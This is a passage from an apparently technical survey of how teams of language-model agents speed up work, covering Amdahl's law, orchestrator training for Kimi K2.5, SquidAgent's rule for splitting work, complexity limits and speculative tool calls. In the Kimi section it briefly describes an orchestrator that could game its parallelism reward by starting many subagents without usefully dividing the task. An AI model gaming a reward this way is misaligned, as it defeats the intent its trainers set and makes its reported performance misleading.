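| 4 | 3.08 | 4.00 | 1.60 | 2.00 | 1.18 | 1.25 |
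| 5 | 3.57 | 5.00 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 1.19 | 1.25 |

If we treat the critical path as the serial share of the work, Amdahl's formula gives the longest time a greedy schedule, one that leaves no agent idle while a subtask is ready, can take. Ignoring overhead, a team that works this way should therefore get at least the speedup the formula gives. Mieczkowski and colleagues instead treat that speedup as an upper limit.

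The way they assigned the work may explain why it behaved like one. According to their appendix, the program dealt out the subtasks in turn and kept each chain with one agent. The appendix does not state whether the agent with the chain also received a share of the free subtasks, but messages from one mixed run suggest that it did. In that run, an agent called Dev1 finished subtask 10, the end of the chain, and then went on to subtasks 15 and 20 while a teammate sat idle. If the program deals the ten free subtasks evenly among N agents, the agent with the chain has 10 + 10/N subtasks to do, and the speedup is

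20/(10 + 10/N) = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/N).

This is Amdahl's formula with a serial share of one half. The same calculation gives Amdahl's curve for the other two versions, apart from rounding when the free subtasks do not divide evenly. If this reading is right, the curve was a real limit, but one set by how the subtasks were assigned. Giving the agent with the chain no other work would have raised the speedup limit for five agents on a mixed project from 1.67 to 2. The experiment is still good evidence that dependencies limit a team, but the teams fell further short of what their graphs allowed than the comparison with Amdahl's curve suggests.

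### Teams that choose their own work

In the second experiment, the agents decided among themselves who would do what. The median speedup fell from 1.36 with assigned work to 0.88, so the typical team took longer than a single agent. Choosing their own work could have made the teams faster, because an agent that runs out of work can take any subtask that is ready.

Conflicts were one reason. Agents edited the same file at the same time, despite a lock meant to prevent this, and overwrote files that teammates had written in earlier rounds. They also tried to write functions that depended on others that didn't exist yet. The median run had 19 failed tests, compared with 4 when the work was assigned. In one run, all three agents claimed the first subtask, a function for formatting numbers, in the same round. One planned to round to two decimal places and another to three.

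Agreeing on the work also took time. If all agents can message one another, a team of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 channels, so two agents have one channel and five have ten. The self-organizing teams sent more messages than the teams with assigned work, and the number rose with team size. They also had more idle rounds, in which an agent sent messages but completed nothing. In one team of four, an agent reported for 13 rounds in a row that it was still blocked on the same subtask. Larger self-organizing teams used more tokens without getting a larger speedup.

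The figures probably overstate how well the self-organizing teams did. Their runs needed 91 retries because agents failed to finish within the round limit, and Mieczkowski and colleagues left out runs that still failed after the retries. Teams with assigned work needed no retries. On the other hand, each subtask was a single function, so coordination made up a large share of every run. With bigger subtasks, the same number of messages would matter less. The models are also no longer the strongest available, and newer ones may coordinate better.

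### Training an orchestrator

A model can also learn to divide work through practice. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2.5 model as an orchestrator, using a method described in the Kimi Team's report *Kimi K2.5* (2026). Only the orchestrator changes during this training. The subagents run on frozen versions of the model saved at an earlier stage, and the orchestrator treats their reports like web pages or the output of a program.

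Freezing the subagents avoids the problem of dividing credit, for which LEAD-RL needs a separate model to judge each subagent's report. It also makes training more stable, because the orchestrator does not have to learn to direct subagents that are changing. To save compute, Moonshot began with small subagents and switched to larger ones later.

The reward for each run has three parts:

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

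The last term, r_perf, measures how well the team did the task. An orchestrator trained on r_perf alone can fall into what the report calls serial collapse, in which it does everything itself instead of learning to delegate. The term r_parallel counters this by rewarding the orchestrator for starting subagents. But the orchestrator can earn that reward by starting many subagents without dividing the task usefully, so r_finish rewards subtasks that subagents complete.

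Moonshot gradually reduces the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that by the end the reward depends only on the result. The two extra rewards are meant to make the orchestrator try delegation often enough to learn when it helps. If they stayed, the orchestrator would keep getting more reward for using subagents, even on tasks that a single agent does better.

Agents still have a reason to work in parallel, because each run has a limited budget of critical steps. Suppose the limit is 100 and a search takes 240 steps in total. A single agent runs out of steps before it finishes. An orchestrator that takes 10 steps itself and assigns 60 to each of four subagents uses 70 critical steps. If it instead assigns 150 steps to one subagent and 30 to each of the others, it needs 160 and fails. However, the budget does not penalize wasted steps in the shorter branches.

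Moonshot chose training tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its limits. The tasks included searches across many independent sources, questions with several lines of reasoning, large batches of downloads, and analysis of long documents. The prompts did not tell the orchestrator to work in parallel. Accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose during training.

### The reported speedup of 3 to 4.5

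*Kimi K2.5* measures the speedup on WideSearch, a benchmark in which agents fill in large tables with facts from the web. It compares how long a single agent and a team took to reach the same item-level F1, a score that combines the share of an agent's entries that are correct with the share of the required entries that it found. As the target score rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time grew from about 1.8 to more than 7 times a common baseline. The team's time stayed between 0.6 and 1.6 times that baseline, so the speedup grew from 3x to 4.5x.

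Tables of this kind suit a team because one subagent can look up a row without waiting for the others. The report also gives higher scores for teams on BrowseComp and on Moonshot's own benchmark of large tasks, but the speedup of 3 to 4.5 times applies only to WideSearch. A programming project with a long chain of dependent steps is unlikely to speed up as much.

Some of the 4.5× speedup at the upper end of the range may also come from the team finding facts that the single agent tended to miss. The single agent scored 72.7% overall on WideSearch, compared with 79.0% for the team. A target of 70% is close to the most the single agent can achieve, and near that point extra time probably adds few correct entries. Efficiency could also be low, since a Kimi K2.5 team can have up to 100 subagents. Outside researchers cannot easily check the training because Moonshot has not published enough to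 reproduce it in full, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) points out.

Moonshot quotes the same range for later models, but as a reduction in critical steps, whereas the K2.5 report measured execution time. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* gives a factor of 3 to 4.5 for Kimi K2.6, which can direct up to 300 subagents, and Kimi's *Agent Swarm* repeats it on a page that offers a K3 version. The reductions in steps and time would match only if steps took about equally long for a single agent and a team. The identical range for three models also suggests that Moonshot reused the K2.5 result, so these pages are weak evidence that the newer teams achieve the same speedup.

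### Waiting for the slowest branch

Even with a perfectly even split, a team usually gets less than the ideal speedup because some branches take longer than others by chance. Suppose each branch of a search takes 10 minutes with probability 0.9 and 30 minutes with probability 0.1, for instance because a website responds slowly. The average is 12 minutes. With k branches running in parallel, the chance that none of them is slow is 0.9^k, so the expected time until all are finished is

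10 + 20(1 − 0.9^k) minutes.

| Branches, one agent each | Expected time for the team | Expected time for one agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 12 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 13.8 | 24 | 1.74 |
| 5 | 18.2 | 60 | 3.30 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 120 | 5.21 |
| 20 | 27.6 | 240 | 8.71 |

Ten agents are only about five times as fast as one, even though the branches are independent and no agent does extra work. Agents lose more time if they often wait for one another. Suppose five agents each do four such searches. If they all wait for the slowest agent after every search, the expected time to finish all the searches is 72.8 minutes. If each agent can start its next search immediately, the expected time falls to 62.7 minutes, because an agent that is slow on one search may be quick on the next.

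In computer science, a straggler is a worker that holds up the others. Mieczkowski and colleagues measured how much longer the slowest agent took than the average in each round. The median gap was 2.64 seconds when agents were assigned work and 1.42 seconds when they chose their own, and it grew with team size in both experiments. They attribute the smaller gap to faster agents picking up unfinished work. The teams that chose their own work were still slower overall, so the smaller gap did not make up for the time they spent on coordination.

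Some of the gap comes from how the work is divided, not from chance. Among teams with assigned work, the gap was 3.91 seconds on mixed projects and 1.73 seconds on highly parallel ones. On a mixed project, the agent assigned the chain of dependent tasks may still be writing code when its teammates have only a short message left to send. A better assignment would reduce this waiting.

Large data-processing systems such as MapReduce reduce chance delays by starting a second copy of a slow job and using whichever copy finishes first. If two agents work on each of the ten branches in the example, a branch is slow only when both of its agents are, with probability 0.01. The expected time falls from 23.0 minutes to 11.9, but the team needs 20 agents. Copying does not help if a branch is slow because it contains more work, since both agents will take equally long.

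### Repeated exploration and merging

Each agent on a team may have to learn separately how the project is organized and what others have already decided. How much this repetition delays the team depends on the slack in the schedule.

In the 24-hour web application, three agents can finish in 14 hours. If each of the two added agents needs an extra hour of reading after the design is ready, the work rises from 24 hours to 26, but the finishing time stays at 14. The agent on the database now finishes at hour 7, an hour before integration can start. The third agent finishes the interface at hour 6 and the tests at hour 9, an hour before the tests are needed. A second extra hour for each agent would not delay the project either, but a third would move the finish to hour 15.

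A team of only two agents has no such spare time. Their best schedule takes 15 hours and keeps both busy from the end of the design until the final testing, so if the added agent needs an hour of reading, the project takes 16 hours. Repeated exploration always uses extra tokens, but it takes extra time only when it falls on the critical path or when the agents have no idle time to absorb it.

Merging is harder to overlap with other work, because the orchestrator often cannot finish it until the last part arrives. Merging time also tends to grow with the number of agents. Suppose a task contains 600 minutes of work that divides evenly, and the orchestrator needs 6 minutes to check each agent's part and fit it in. With P agents, the task takes 600/P + 6P minutes. Five agents take 150 minutes and ten take 120, but twenty take 150 again because merging takes 120 of those minutes. The maximum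 speedup is therefore 5, with ten agents.

Merging is also difficult for models. When Gao and colleagues had a model grade the orchestrators in SwarmBench, combining results received lower scores than splitting the task or delegating the parts. The gap was largest on long-form writing and on filling in tables from web searches. A poor merge can lower quality, and repairing it can add time.

### A rule for when to split the work

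*SquidAgent* describes a system that weighs these costs before it starts any subagents. An orchestrator first draws a dependency graph and divides it into layers. The steps in a layer depend only on earlier layers, so they could all run in parallel. Let τ_i be the estimated cost of step i, C_exp the cost of repeated exploration, and C_align the cost of making the separate parts consistent. Running the layer in parallel is worthwhile if

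Σ τ_i > max τ_i + C_exp + C_align.

The left side is the time one agent takes to do the steps one after another. The right side is the time for the longest step plus the two overheads.

The system measures all these quantities in output tokens, because models are poor at predicting how long their own work will take. For 59 subtasks, the rank correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.77 for tokens and 0.16 for time. Models tend to predict the time a human engineer would need. But token counts leave out time spent waiting for slow tools and websites, so the rule suits tasks in which the model spends most of its time writing.

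SquidAgent also tries to reduce the overheads. Each subagent starts with a copy of the orchestrator's conversation, so it already has the plan and the decisions behind it, and the system treats C_exp as zero. Before a parallel layer begins, the orchestrator writes shared conventions, such as names, notation and file formats. The system uses the estimated length of that text as C_align.

Because the estimates are rough, SquidAgent runs a layer in parallel only if the estimated serial length in tokens is more than 1.9 times the parallel length. One test task was a mathematics textbook with six chapters and four appendices that cite exact theorem numbers. The ratio for the chapters was 5.09, so they ran in parallel. The reported ratio for the appendices was 1.45, so one agent wrote all four. Running them in parallel would have required 6,000 tokens for the conventions alone. If each appendix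 takes about 3,400 tokens, the serial length is 13,600 tokens and the parallel length is 9,400 (the conventions plus one appendix, since all four would be written at the same time), which gives the reported ratio.

The margin matters because the estimates can be wrong. In a separate test on the textbook, they put parallel appendices at nearly twice as fast, but the system produced 34 to 41 words per second with parallel appendices and 45 to 51 with serial ones. A rule that split every layer with a ratio above 1 would have chosen the slower, parallel option.

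The main evaluation used nine tasks, including games, an online shop, technical documentation and slides. Every system ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and another model graded the results against checklists. The table shows averages for SquidAgent, three other multi-agent systems, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code without added instructions for managing a team.

| System | Seconds | Words delivered | Quality score |
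|---|---|---|---|
| SquidAgent | 483 | 18,787 | 98.2% |
| Claude Code | 1,232 | 18,023 | 97.1% |
| Flow | 897 | 10,465 | 81.2% |
| MacNet | 313 | 5,102 | 62.1% |
| AgentConductor | 229 | 4,396 | 81.6% |

SquidAgent was about 2.6 times as fast as Claude Code and produced a similar amount of text of similar quality. MacNet and AgentConductor finished sooner but produced less than a third as much text and scored lower on quality. Flow, which runs subagents in parallel, took 1,153 seconds on the mathematics textbook, compared with 757 for Claude Code.

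The speedup over Claude Code ranged from 1.3 on the textbook to 5.2 on a set of compression programs. Parallel work may not explain all of the speedup, since SquidAgent's orchestrator also has instructions to keep its messages short. The 1.9 margin came from tests on the textbook, which is one of the nine tasks. The speedup was 1.48 on three further tasks from the paper that introduced Flow: a conference website, a game and a set of slides.

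Further tests on four of the nine tasks support the rule. When the system ran every possible layer in parallel, its output fell 32%, from 42.9 words per second to 29.1. Starting subagents without the orchestrator's conversation reduced output by 28%, and leaving out the shared conventions reduced it by 24%.

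## Are some tasks sequential whatever the team?

The web application's 14-hour span is for one plan for building it, and another plan might have a shorter span. A firmer limit would be the smallest span of any method that solves the same problem, because no plan or team could finish faster. This minimal span only makes sense for a whole class of inputs, such as all lists of numbers to be added, because for any single input some method prints the right answer in one step. Computer scientists therefore ask how fast the minimal span grows as inputs get longer.

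### Regrouping a chain into a tree

A team can add up 16 numbers partly in parallel, although the usual method is sequential. That method keeps a running total, and each of its 15 additions after the first needs the result of the one before, so its work and span are both 15. A team can instead add the numbers in pairs to get 8 totals, add those in pairs to get 4, and continue until one total is left. This also takes 15 additions, but the longest chain contains only 4. For n numbers, the span falls from n − 1 to about log₂ n, while the work stays the same. *Parallel Primitives for Multi-Agent Workflows*, a company blog post from Doubleword, applies the idea to language models. Merging n items one at a time takes about n model calls in a row, while merging them in a tree takes about log n rounds.

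Regrouping works because addition is associative, which means (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c). Many series of changes can be regrouped in the same way. Suppose five bins hold one ball each, and there are 1,000 instructions such as "swap the contents of bins 1 and 3". An agent given only swaps 501 to 600 doesn't know which ball is where, but it can still work out the net effect of those swaps, such as that whatever was in bin 1 ends up in bin 4. Two net effects combine into one, so ten agents can each condense 100 swaps and then merge their results in a tree.

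An agent that starts in the middle of a chain has to allow for every state the earlier steps might have left. This is easy with five bins, because one short list of moves covers all 120 arrangements of the balls. It is infeasible for an agent told to continue a program from an unknown intermediate state, because there are far too many possible states.

### A run as a graph of tokens

In *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025) worked out what such regrouping can do for teams of language models. They draw a run as a graph in which each node is one agent at one moment. When an agent writes a token for its own use, an arrow leads to its own next moment, and when it sends a token, an arrow leads to the agent that receives it. An agent can take in only one token at a time. The team's w agents divide an input of length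 N equally.

The size of a run is its number of nodes, which corresponds to work. Its depth is the length of the longest path along the arrows, which corresponds to span. Its width is the number of agents, and its communication is the number of times an agent sends something. Reading the input adds nothing to these measures, because a transformer (the kind of neural network behind most language models) can process all the text it receives at once.

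Three results hold for every task. One is that adding agents never reduces the size by more than a constant factor. In the proof, a single agent simulates the team. At each step it writes a label for the agent whose turn it is, then the token that agent would have written, using only the tokens that agent would have seen. It therefore writes about two tokens for each node in the team's run. The proof assumes that all this text fits in the single agent's context, so a team can still help when a real agent would run out of context.

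Another result, this model's version of the Work Law, is that the depth is at least the size divided by the number of agents. The remaining result is that depth can fall only if communication grows. Suppose a fixed number of messages is enough for a task, however long the input is and however many agents share it. If each agent gets a single token of the input, it has so little to process that the whole run has a fixed depth. But then one agent can match the team, so the task had no long chain for the team to shorten. A transformer with some extra layers can work out every agent's few steps while it reads the input, and then write a fixed number of tokens to replay the messages.

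### Lookup, state changes and chains of links

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues then analyzed three kinds of task. The table leaves out constant factors.

| Task | Size | Depth | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up one item | w | constant | constant |
| Tracking state changes | N | N/w + log w | w |
| Following k links in turn | wk | k | k |

In the lookup task, each agent holds part of a list of paired items, such as names and phone numbers, and every agent knows which name to look for. A transformer can find a matching name in one step, and the agent whose part of the list contains the name reports the number to a manager. A lone agent would be just as quick, so the team's only advantage is that it can hold a longer list.

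For state changes, the agents condense their own shares and then merge the results in a tree. With 1,000 changes, ten agents take 100 steps for their shares and 4 rounds to merge, a depth of about 104 instead of 1,000. A hundred agents need about 17, and a thousand need about 11, nearly all of it merging. (These figures count each change and each merge as one step, although a real model would write several tokens for each.)

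This is close to the best possible depth. The simplest example is parity, which is whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s. An earlier theorem shows that a single transformer of the kind modeled here must write a number of tokens proportional to N to compute it. Since a team cannot reduce the size by more than a constant factor, its depth must be at least proportional to N/w. Every agent must also send at least one message, because any share of the string can change the answer.

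A chain of links is a question such as "Who is the boss of the friend of George?" The facts needed to answer it are scattered among the agents. The manager asks who George's friend is, the agent with that fact replies, and the manager then asks everyone for that person's boss. A question with 1,000 links takes about 1,000 rounds whether the team has two agents or a hundred, and a lone agent also needs about 1,000 steps.

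To show that a team can't do much better, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues consider two agents that hold the facts for alternate links. A known result on communication between two parties implies that the agents must exchange a number of bits that grows in proportion to k. Each token carries only about log(N + k) bits, so the depth is at least proportional to k/log(N + k). For 1,000 links and 10,000 facts, the logarithm is about 13, so the proof doesn't rule out a method with roughly a thirteenth of the depth.

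The proof also assumes an unlucky division of the facts. Google Research gives an example of a luckier division from Chain-of-Agents, a system in which workers read pieces of a text in order and pass notes on. To find A's grandchild, the second worker notes that A's child is B, and the fourth reads that B's child is C, so one pass is enough. If the pieces came in the opposite order, the worker who read about B's child would not yet know that B mattered.

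Links can also be regrouped into a tree in principle, but this takes much more work than regrouping swaps. Suppose the facts concern 50 people. An agent that takes links 501 to 600 doesn't know which person the chain will have reached, so it may have to follow those links from all 50. That could take 5,000 lookups, five times as many as following the whole chain once. The agent would also need all the facts for its links, which other agents may hold.

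### Tests on language models

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested these predictions mainly on two models from 2024, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. A program determined in advance which agent would send what to whom. For comparison, eight agents each attempted the whole task independently and then voted.

In the lookup test, Llama-3.1-8B had to find one sentence hidden at one of 11 positions in a collection of essays, with texts ranging from 10,000 to 100,000 words. The voters were right about 94% of the time on average across all lengths and positions, and workers that each read 2,000 words were right 99.6% of the time. At 100,000 words, the voters' accuracy fell to 73%, while the workers made no errors. This fits the prediction that dividing up a lookup helps with long inputs.

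On parity, the tree was more accurate than voting, and its lead grew with the length of the string. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues estimated depth by adding up the average number of tokens at each level of the tree. Depth fell as communication increased, but rose slightly when communication was highest, because every agent repeated the question and explained the procedure before answering. The researchers also prove that at a depth of about log N, voting without messages would need a number of agents that grows exponentially in some power of N, while a tree needs only N.

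A tree does give errors more places to enter. If each call to the model is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the final parity is wrong whenever an odd number of calls fail. For M calls, the probability of this is

(1 − (1 − 2ε)^M)/2.

Suppose each call handles four bits and is wrong 1% of the time. A 64-bit string takes 21 calls, and the final answer is wrong 17% of the time. A 256-bit string takes 85 calls, and the final answer is wrong 41% of the time, which is not much better than guessing.

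Another test, with balls and bins, is weaker evidence for regrouping. The manager learns from the prompts that each worker began with the positions the previous worker had left, so the agents seem to have followed the chain in order.

In the tests on chains of links, each question had 4 to 20 links, and the agents shared 100, 200 or 500 facts, 20 per worker. Depth rose with the number of links, as predicted. Asking for one link at a time was generally more accurate than voting, especially on long chains, though voting was sometimes more accurate at four links. These tests show that the recommended methods behave roughly as the theory predicts. They don't establish whether any other method could be faster, which is a question the proofs address.

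### P-completeness

The limit on following links comes partly from how little the agents can tell each other at once. For processors that share data freely, computer scientists count a problem as parallel if it can be solved in time that grows no faster than some power of log n, where n is the input size, using a number of processors that grows no faster than some power of n. This class of problems, called NC, includes following links, because enough processors could follow each link from every possible starting point at once and join the results in a tree.

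A larger class, P, contains the problems that a single processor can solve in time that grows no faster than some power of n. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it quickly in parallel. A fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in P, which would make NC and P the same. Most computer scientists believe that NC and P are different, though nobody has proved it, so they treat P-completeness as the standard evidence that a problem has no fast parallel method.

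The best-known example is the circuit value problem. Given a set of logic gates, their connections and the circuit's input values, the task is to find the final output. The obvious method works out each gate after the gates that feed it. The difficult circuits are those that use a gate's result more than once. If every result goes to only one other gate, the circuit is a tree, and a fast parallel method exists even when the tree is long and thin.

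A team can still solve some instances of a P-complete problem much faster than one worker can. Suppose a circuit has a million gates in 1,000 layers of 1,000 gates, and each layer depends on the one before. One worker needs a million steps, but 1,000 workers can finish in 1,000 steps by taking one layer at a time. The conjecture, if true, implies only that no method can reduce the time for every circuit to a power of log n, which doesn't rule out a thousandfold speedup on this one.

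### The serial scaling hypothesis

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) apply this theory to machine learning. They argue that progress on many important problems, including reasoning, decision-making and modeling physical systems, requires more sequential computation, not just more parallel computation. They call a problem inherently serial if it lies outside TC, which is the same class as NC.

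On a companion page, Liu and colleagues compare predicting the motion of one ball bouncing around a box with predicting the motion of five. A formula gives the single ball's position at any later time. With five balls, each collision depends on earlier ones, and they argue that a prediction has to work through the collisions in order. The formal version of the argument is that colliding balls, suitably arranged, can act as a computer, so a general shortcut for predicting them would be a shortcut for any computation.

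A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it does a fixed number of sequential steps to produce each token. Liu and colleagues conclude that a single pass cannot solve inherently serial problems in general, however wide the network is. Writing out a chain of reasoning adds a pass for every token, and the chain can grow with the problem. They therefore want researchers to report sequential and parallel computation separately, and hardware makers to build faster processors as well as more parallel ones. If Liu and colleagues are right, adding agents won't replace longer reasoning on inherently serial problems.

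As evidence, they cite an experiment on four mathematics benchmarks in which longer chains of reasoning beat a majority vote among shorter attempts with the same total number of tokens. In another experiment, on controlling a simulated humanoid body, a network with twice as many layers outperformed one that was 16 times as wide. Both results fit the hypothesis. But the shorter attempts in the mathematics experiment shared no intermediate results, so that experiment doesn't show how well a team would do if it divided the problem.

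Liu and colleagues acknowledge several limits. If NC equals P, no problem in P would count as serial under their definition. Their results also concern the worst case, so a parallel method might still handle most inputs in practice. Approximate answers may be easier to compute in parallel, although Liu and colleagues construct decision problems in which finding even a roughly optimal choice is inherently serial if the conjecture holds. For problems harder than those in P, the total amount of work may matter more than the length of the chain.

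Another objection is that machine learning is largely a search for shortcuts. Liu and colleagues accept this, but reply that any task has a limited number of shortcuts, and the steps that remain must be done in order. They add that people can sometimes change the task. For example, predicting a room's temperature and pressure doesn't require following the collisions between particles, as predicting every particle would.

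The argument about mathematics is less convincing than the one about physics. Liu and colleagues note that solving a school word problem means working through a graph of quantities, much like evaluating a circuit. This suggests that someone could write word problems that are hard to solve in parallel, but it is weak evidence about ordinary ones, which may need only a few steps in sequence. In harder mathematics, much of the effort goes into finding an approach, and several agents can try different approaches at once.

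### Debugging

None of these theorems determines how much of debugging must be sequential. Predicting what an arbitrary program will do is as hard to parallelize as any problem in P, so some faults may show up only after a long computation that no team can shorten much. But running the program is often quick, and the long chain in an agent's log usually consists of the agent's rounds of testing, reading the result and deciding what to try next. A different method may need fewer rounds.

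Suppose a program worked 1,000 changes ago and fails now, and exactly one change introduced the fault. A lone agent can test the middle version, discard half of the changes and repeat, which takes 10 tests in a row. Ten agents can test ten versions at once and reduce the candidates from 1,000 to at most 91, then to 9, then to 1. They finish in three rounds but run up to 30 tests. The problem can therefore be solved in fewer sequential steps than the lone agent took, even though each of its tests depended on the one before.

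Other faults are harder to separate. If a program crashes at its first fault, tests cannot expose a second fault further on until someone repairs the first. An agent that relies only on running the program therefore needs at least ten rounds for ten faults hidden in this way. An agent that reads the code might find several at once, but how often this works depends on the actual programs and agents and cannot be derived from complexity theory.

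## How can the longest chain be shortened?

A team can shorten a chain by making its steps faster or by removing some of the waits between them. To remove a wait, agents can start a likely next step before the current one ends, agree on an interface so they can build both sides at once, or change their tests so one fault no longer stops everyone.

### Faster steps

AI companies now charge extra to run the same model faster. With Anthropic's *Fast mode*, a model generates up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second, although it may not start any sooner. At its launch in February 2026, Fast mode cost $150 per million output tokens with Claude Opus 4.6, six times the normal rate (Willison, *Claude*, 2026). With the newer Claude Opus 5.5, it costs $40. OpenAI's *Fast mode* also offers up to 2.5 times the standard speed, at twice the standard price for GPT-5.6 Sol.

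OpenAI also has a faster tier that runs on hardware from the chip company Cerebras. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives a top speed of 750 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol, up to 14 times the standard speed. For the newer GPT-6.2 models, *Flagship models* lists this tier at three times the standard price through February 2027 and six times from March.

How much this shortens a run depends on how long the agent waits for tools. If tools take a fraction f of the time and the model writes s times as fast, Amdahl's formula gives the speedup of the whole run as

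1/(f + (1 − f)/s).

The table applies this to SWE-Marathon, the benchmark of very long programming tasks on which Yu and colleagues measured tool time.

| Task | Time spent on tools | Speedup if writing is 2.5 times as fast | Speedup if writing is 14 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zstd decoder (lowest share) | 3.6% | 2.37 | 9.54 |
| Median task | 12.0% | 2.12 | 5.47 |
| Parameter golf (highest share) | 74.0% | 1.18 | 1.32 |

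These figures are slightly optimistic because they count all the time outside tools as writing. In *SPORK*'s runs on BrowseComp, the benchmark of hard web searches, writing took 57.2% of the time and tools took 36.6%. The rest went to reading the input and to overhead. Writing 14 times as fast would make such a run 2.13 times as fast, and tools would then take 78% of the time.

Extra speed is worth paying for only on the critical path. Other steps add to the cost but not to the time, as *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out. Suppose a faster model halves the time of any step in the web application but costs twice as much. Using it for the database, the interface and the tests leaves the finishing time at 14 hours. Using it for the four steps on the critical path cuts the time to 8 hours, and the route through the database becomes the longest. Using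 it for the database as well cuts the time to 7 hours, and a team of four gains nothing more by speeding up the interface and the tests. *EffGen* (2026), which describes a framework for agents built on small models, therefore gives priority to events on the critical path, though it notes that speeding up other events may still save resources.

Giving easy steps to a smaller model is another way to speed them up. *AgentRouter* (2026) describes a small classifier that picks one of four model sizes for each step in less than 5 milliseconds. In its example, an agent analyzes a document in seven steps. Giving four of them to a small model cut the cost from $0.42 to $0.18 with no measurable loss of quality. This is evidence about cost, but the time saved would depend on whether the easy steps are on the critical path and on how often the small model gets them wrong. If the small model takes half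 as long but the large one has to redo a fraction q of its steps, the average step takes 0.5 + q times as long as before. The switch then saves time only if q is below one half and the agent notices each error at once.

Agents can also spend less time waiting for tools by running fewer tests at a time. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes a project at Anthropic with 16 agents, which tended to spend hours running tests. Carlini added an option to run a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent always gets the same sample, so it can tell when a change breaks a test that used to pass, but different agents get different samples. With 10% samples, the chance that at least one of the 16 agents runs any given test is 1 − 0.9^16, or 81%.

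### Starting the next step early

Processors have long used speculative execution, which means starting a step before it is certain to be needed and keeping the result only if the guess was right. *SPORK*, from July 2026, applies this to an agent's tool calls. Normally a model reasons for several seconds, writes a call and then waits for the tool. SPORK tries to run the tool while the model is still reasoning:

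1. The model begins its reasoning as usual.
2. After the first token, the system starts a second stream of output from the same model and makes it write a tool call immediately. The server has already processed the text so far, so this takes about 0.35 seconds instead of 1.6.
3. The system checks the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in the tool's name. If the lowest is at least 0.90, it runs the tool. If not, it can guess again once the model has reasoned further.
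4. When the model writes its real call, the system compares the two. If the tool and all its arguments match, the agent uses the early result. If anything differs, the system discards the result and runs the real call.

A wrong guess can still save a little time, because its opening tokens often match the real call and the model can check several tokens together faster than it can write them one by one.

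The system works only with tools that read data, because a wrong guess that sent an email or changed a file would be hard to undo.

Guesses made early in the model's reasoning usually name the right tool but rarely get all its arguments right. On GAIA, a benchmark of general questions that need web searches, guesses made at the first token named the right tool 98.3% of the time but got every argument right only 7.6% of the time. The share with every argument right rose to 61.0% when the model was 80% of the way through its reasoning and to 97.5% at the end.

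Later guesses are therefore better but save less time. Let p be the chance that a guess is right, h the time it hides when it is right, and c the time it costs when it is wrong. The expected saving per step is

p·h − (1 − p)·c,

which is positive when p is greater than c/(h + c). If a right guess hides 4 seconds and a wrong one costs 1 second, guesses have to be right more than 20% of the time. Now suppose the model reasons for 10 seconds, the tool takes 5 seconds and a wrong guess costs 0.35 seconds. With the accuracy measured on GAIA, the best of three possible moments to guess is late in the reasoning but before its end.

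| When the system guesses | Chance of being right | Time hidden if right | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 7.6% | 5 s | 0.06 s |
| 80% of the way through | 61.0% | 2 s | 1.08 s |
| At the end | 97.5% | 0 s | −0.01 s |

On 165 GAIA questions, SPORK reduced the median time per question from 34.7 seconds to 31.2, or 10%. The time within which 95% of questions finished fell more, from 131.9 seconds to 108.1, or 18%, and accuracy stayed within one percentage point. On HotpotQA, where the tool is a Wikipedia search that takes 0.9 seconds on average, the slow questions finished only 1.06 times as fast. In a simulated customer service test, the average speedup rose from 1.09 with half-second tools to 1.18 with five-second tools. When the model skipped its reasoning, the tool had almost no time to run in parallel with the model, and SPORK made runs slower.

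These gains are modest partly because tools take only 16% to 37% of the time on *SPORK*'s three workloads. Hiding all of that time would make the runs 1.19, 1.23 and 1.58 times as fast. Running tool calls in parallel can't replace SPORK's approach, since only 15–25% of calls in GAIA and in SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, could run alongside the previous call. SPORK can help with the other calls too, because it runs a tool during the reasoning that leads up to the call.

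Even so, the real saving can be far below the limit. BrowseComp's limit is 1.58, and its tool calls took 8.92 seconds on average. But 36% of them took less than 0.72 seconds, the time needed to make a guess, and another 47% took less than 2 seconds. Without the confidence check, the system accepted 38.8% of guesses, and each accepted guess hid only 1.03 seconds on average. That comes to 0.4 seconds in a turn of roughly 24 seconds.

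### Guessing several steps ahead

Yu and colleagues' system goes further by guessing whole sequences of calls. A small model proposes the next call and another model predicts its result, so the small model can propose the following call without waiting for the real result. Each proposed call runs in its own copy of the workspace. When the main model makes the same call, the system accepts the result only if nothing the call read has changed since. If the call was right but its predicted result was wrong, the agent keeps the real result and loses only the later guesses based on the prediction.

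| Benchmark | Measured speedup | Limit with unlimited copies of the workspace |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.31 | 1.54 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 1.35 | 1.67 |
| SWE-Marathon | 1.27 | 1.32 |

The limits in the last column assume that the main model's writing and the recorded dependencies stay the same. On SWE-Marathon, a version that guessed only one call ahead and ran only calls without side effects reached a speedup of 1.16. The full system helped more on tasks that spent more of their time on tools. Its average speedup was 1.07 on tasks where tools took less than 15% of the time and 1.60 where they took more than 40%. Long chains of correct guesses were rare, and none had more than four accepted calls. Most of the benefit came from starting slow tests early.

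Guessing uses about 2.1 seconds of extra computing for every second of elapsed time it saves. The graphics processors that make the guesses could instead run nearly one more agent. Preparing and checking a guess takes 1 to 3 seconds for a simple read and 8 to 12 seconds if the call needs its own copy of the data, so guessing a file read that takes a fraction of a second is rarely worthwhile.

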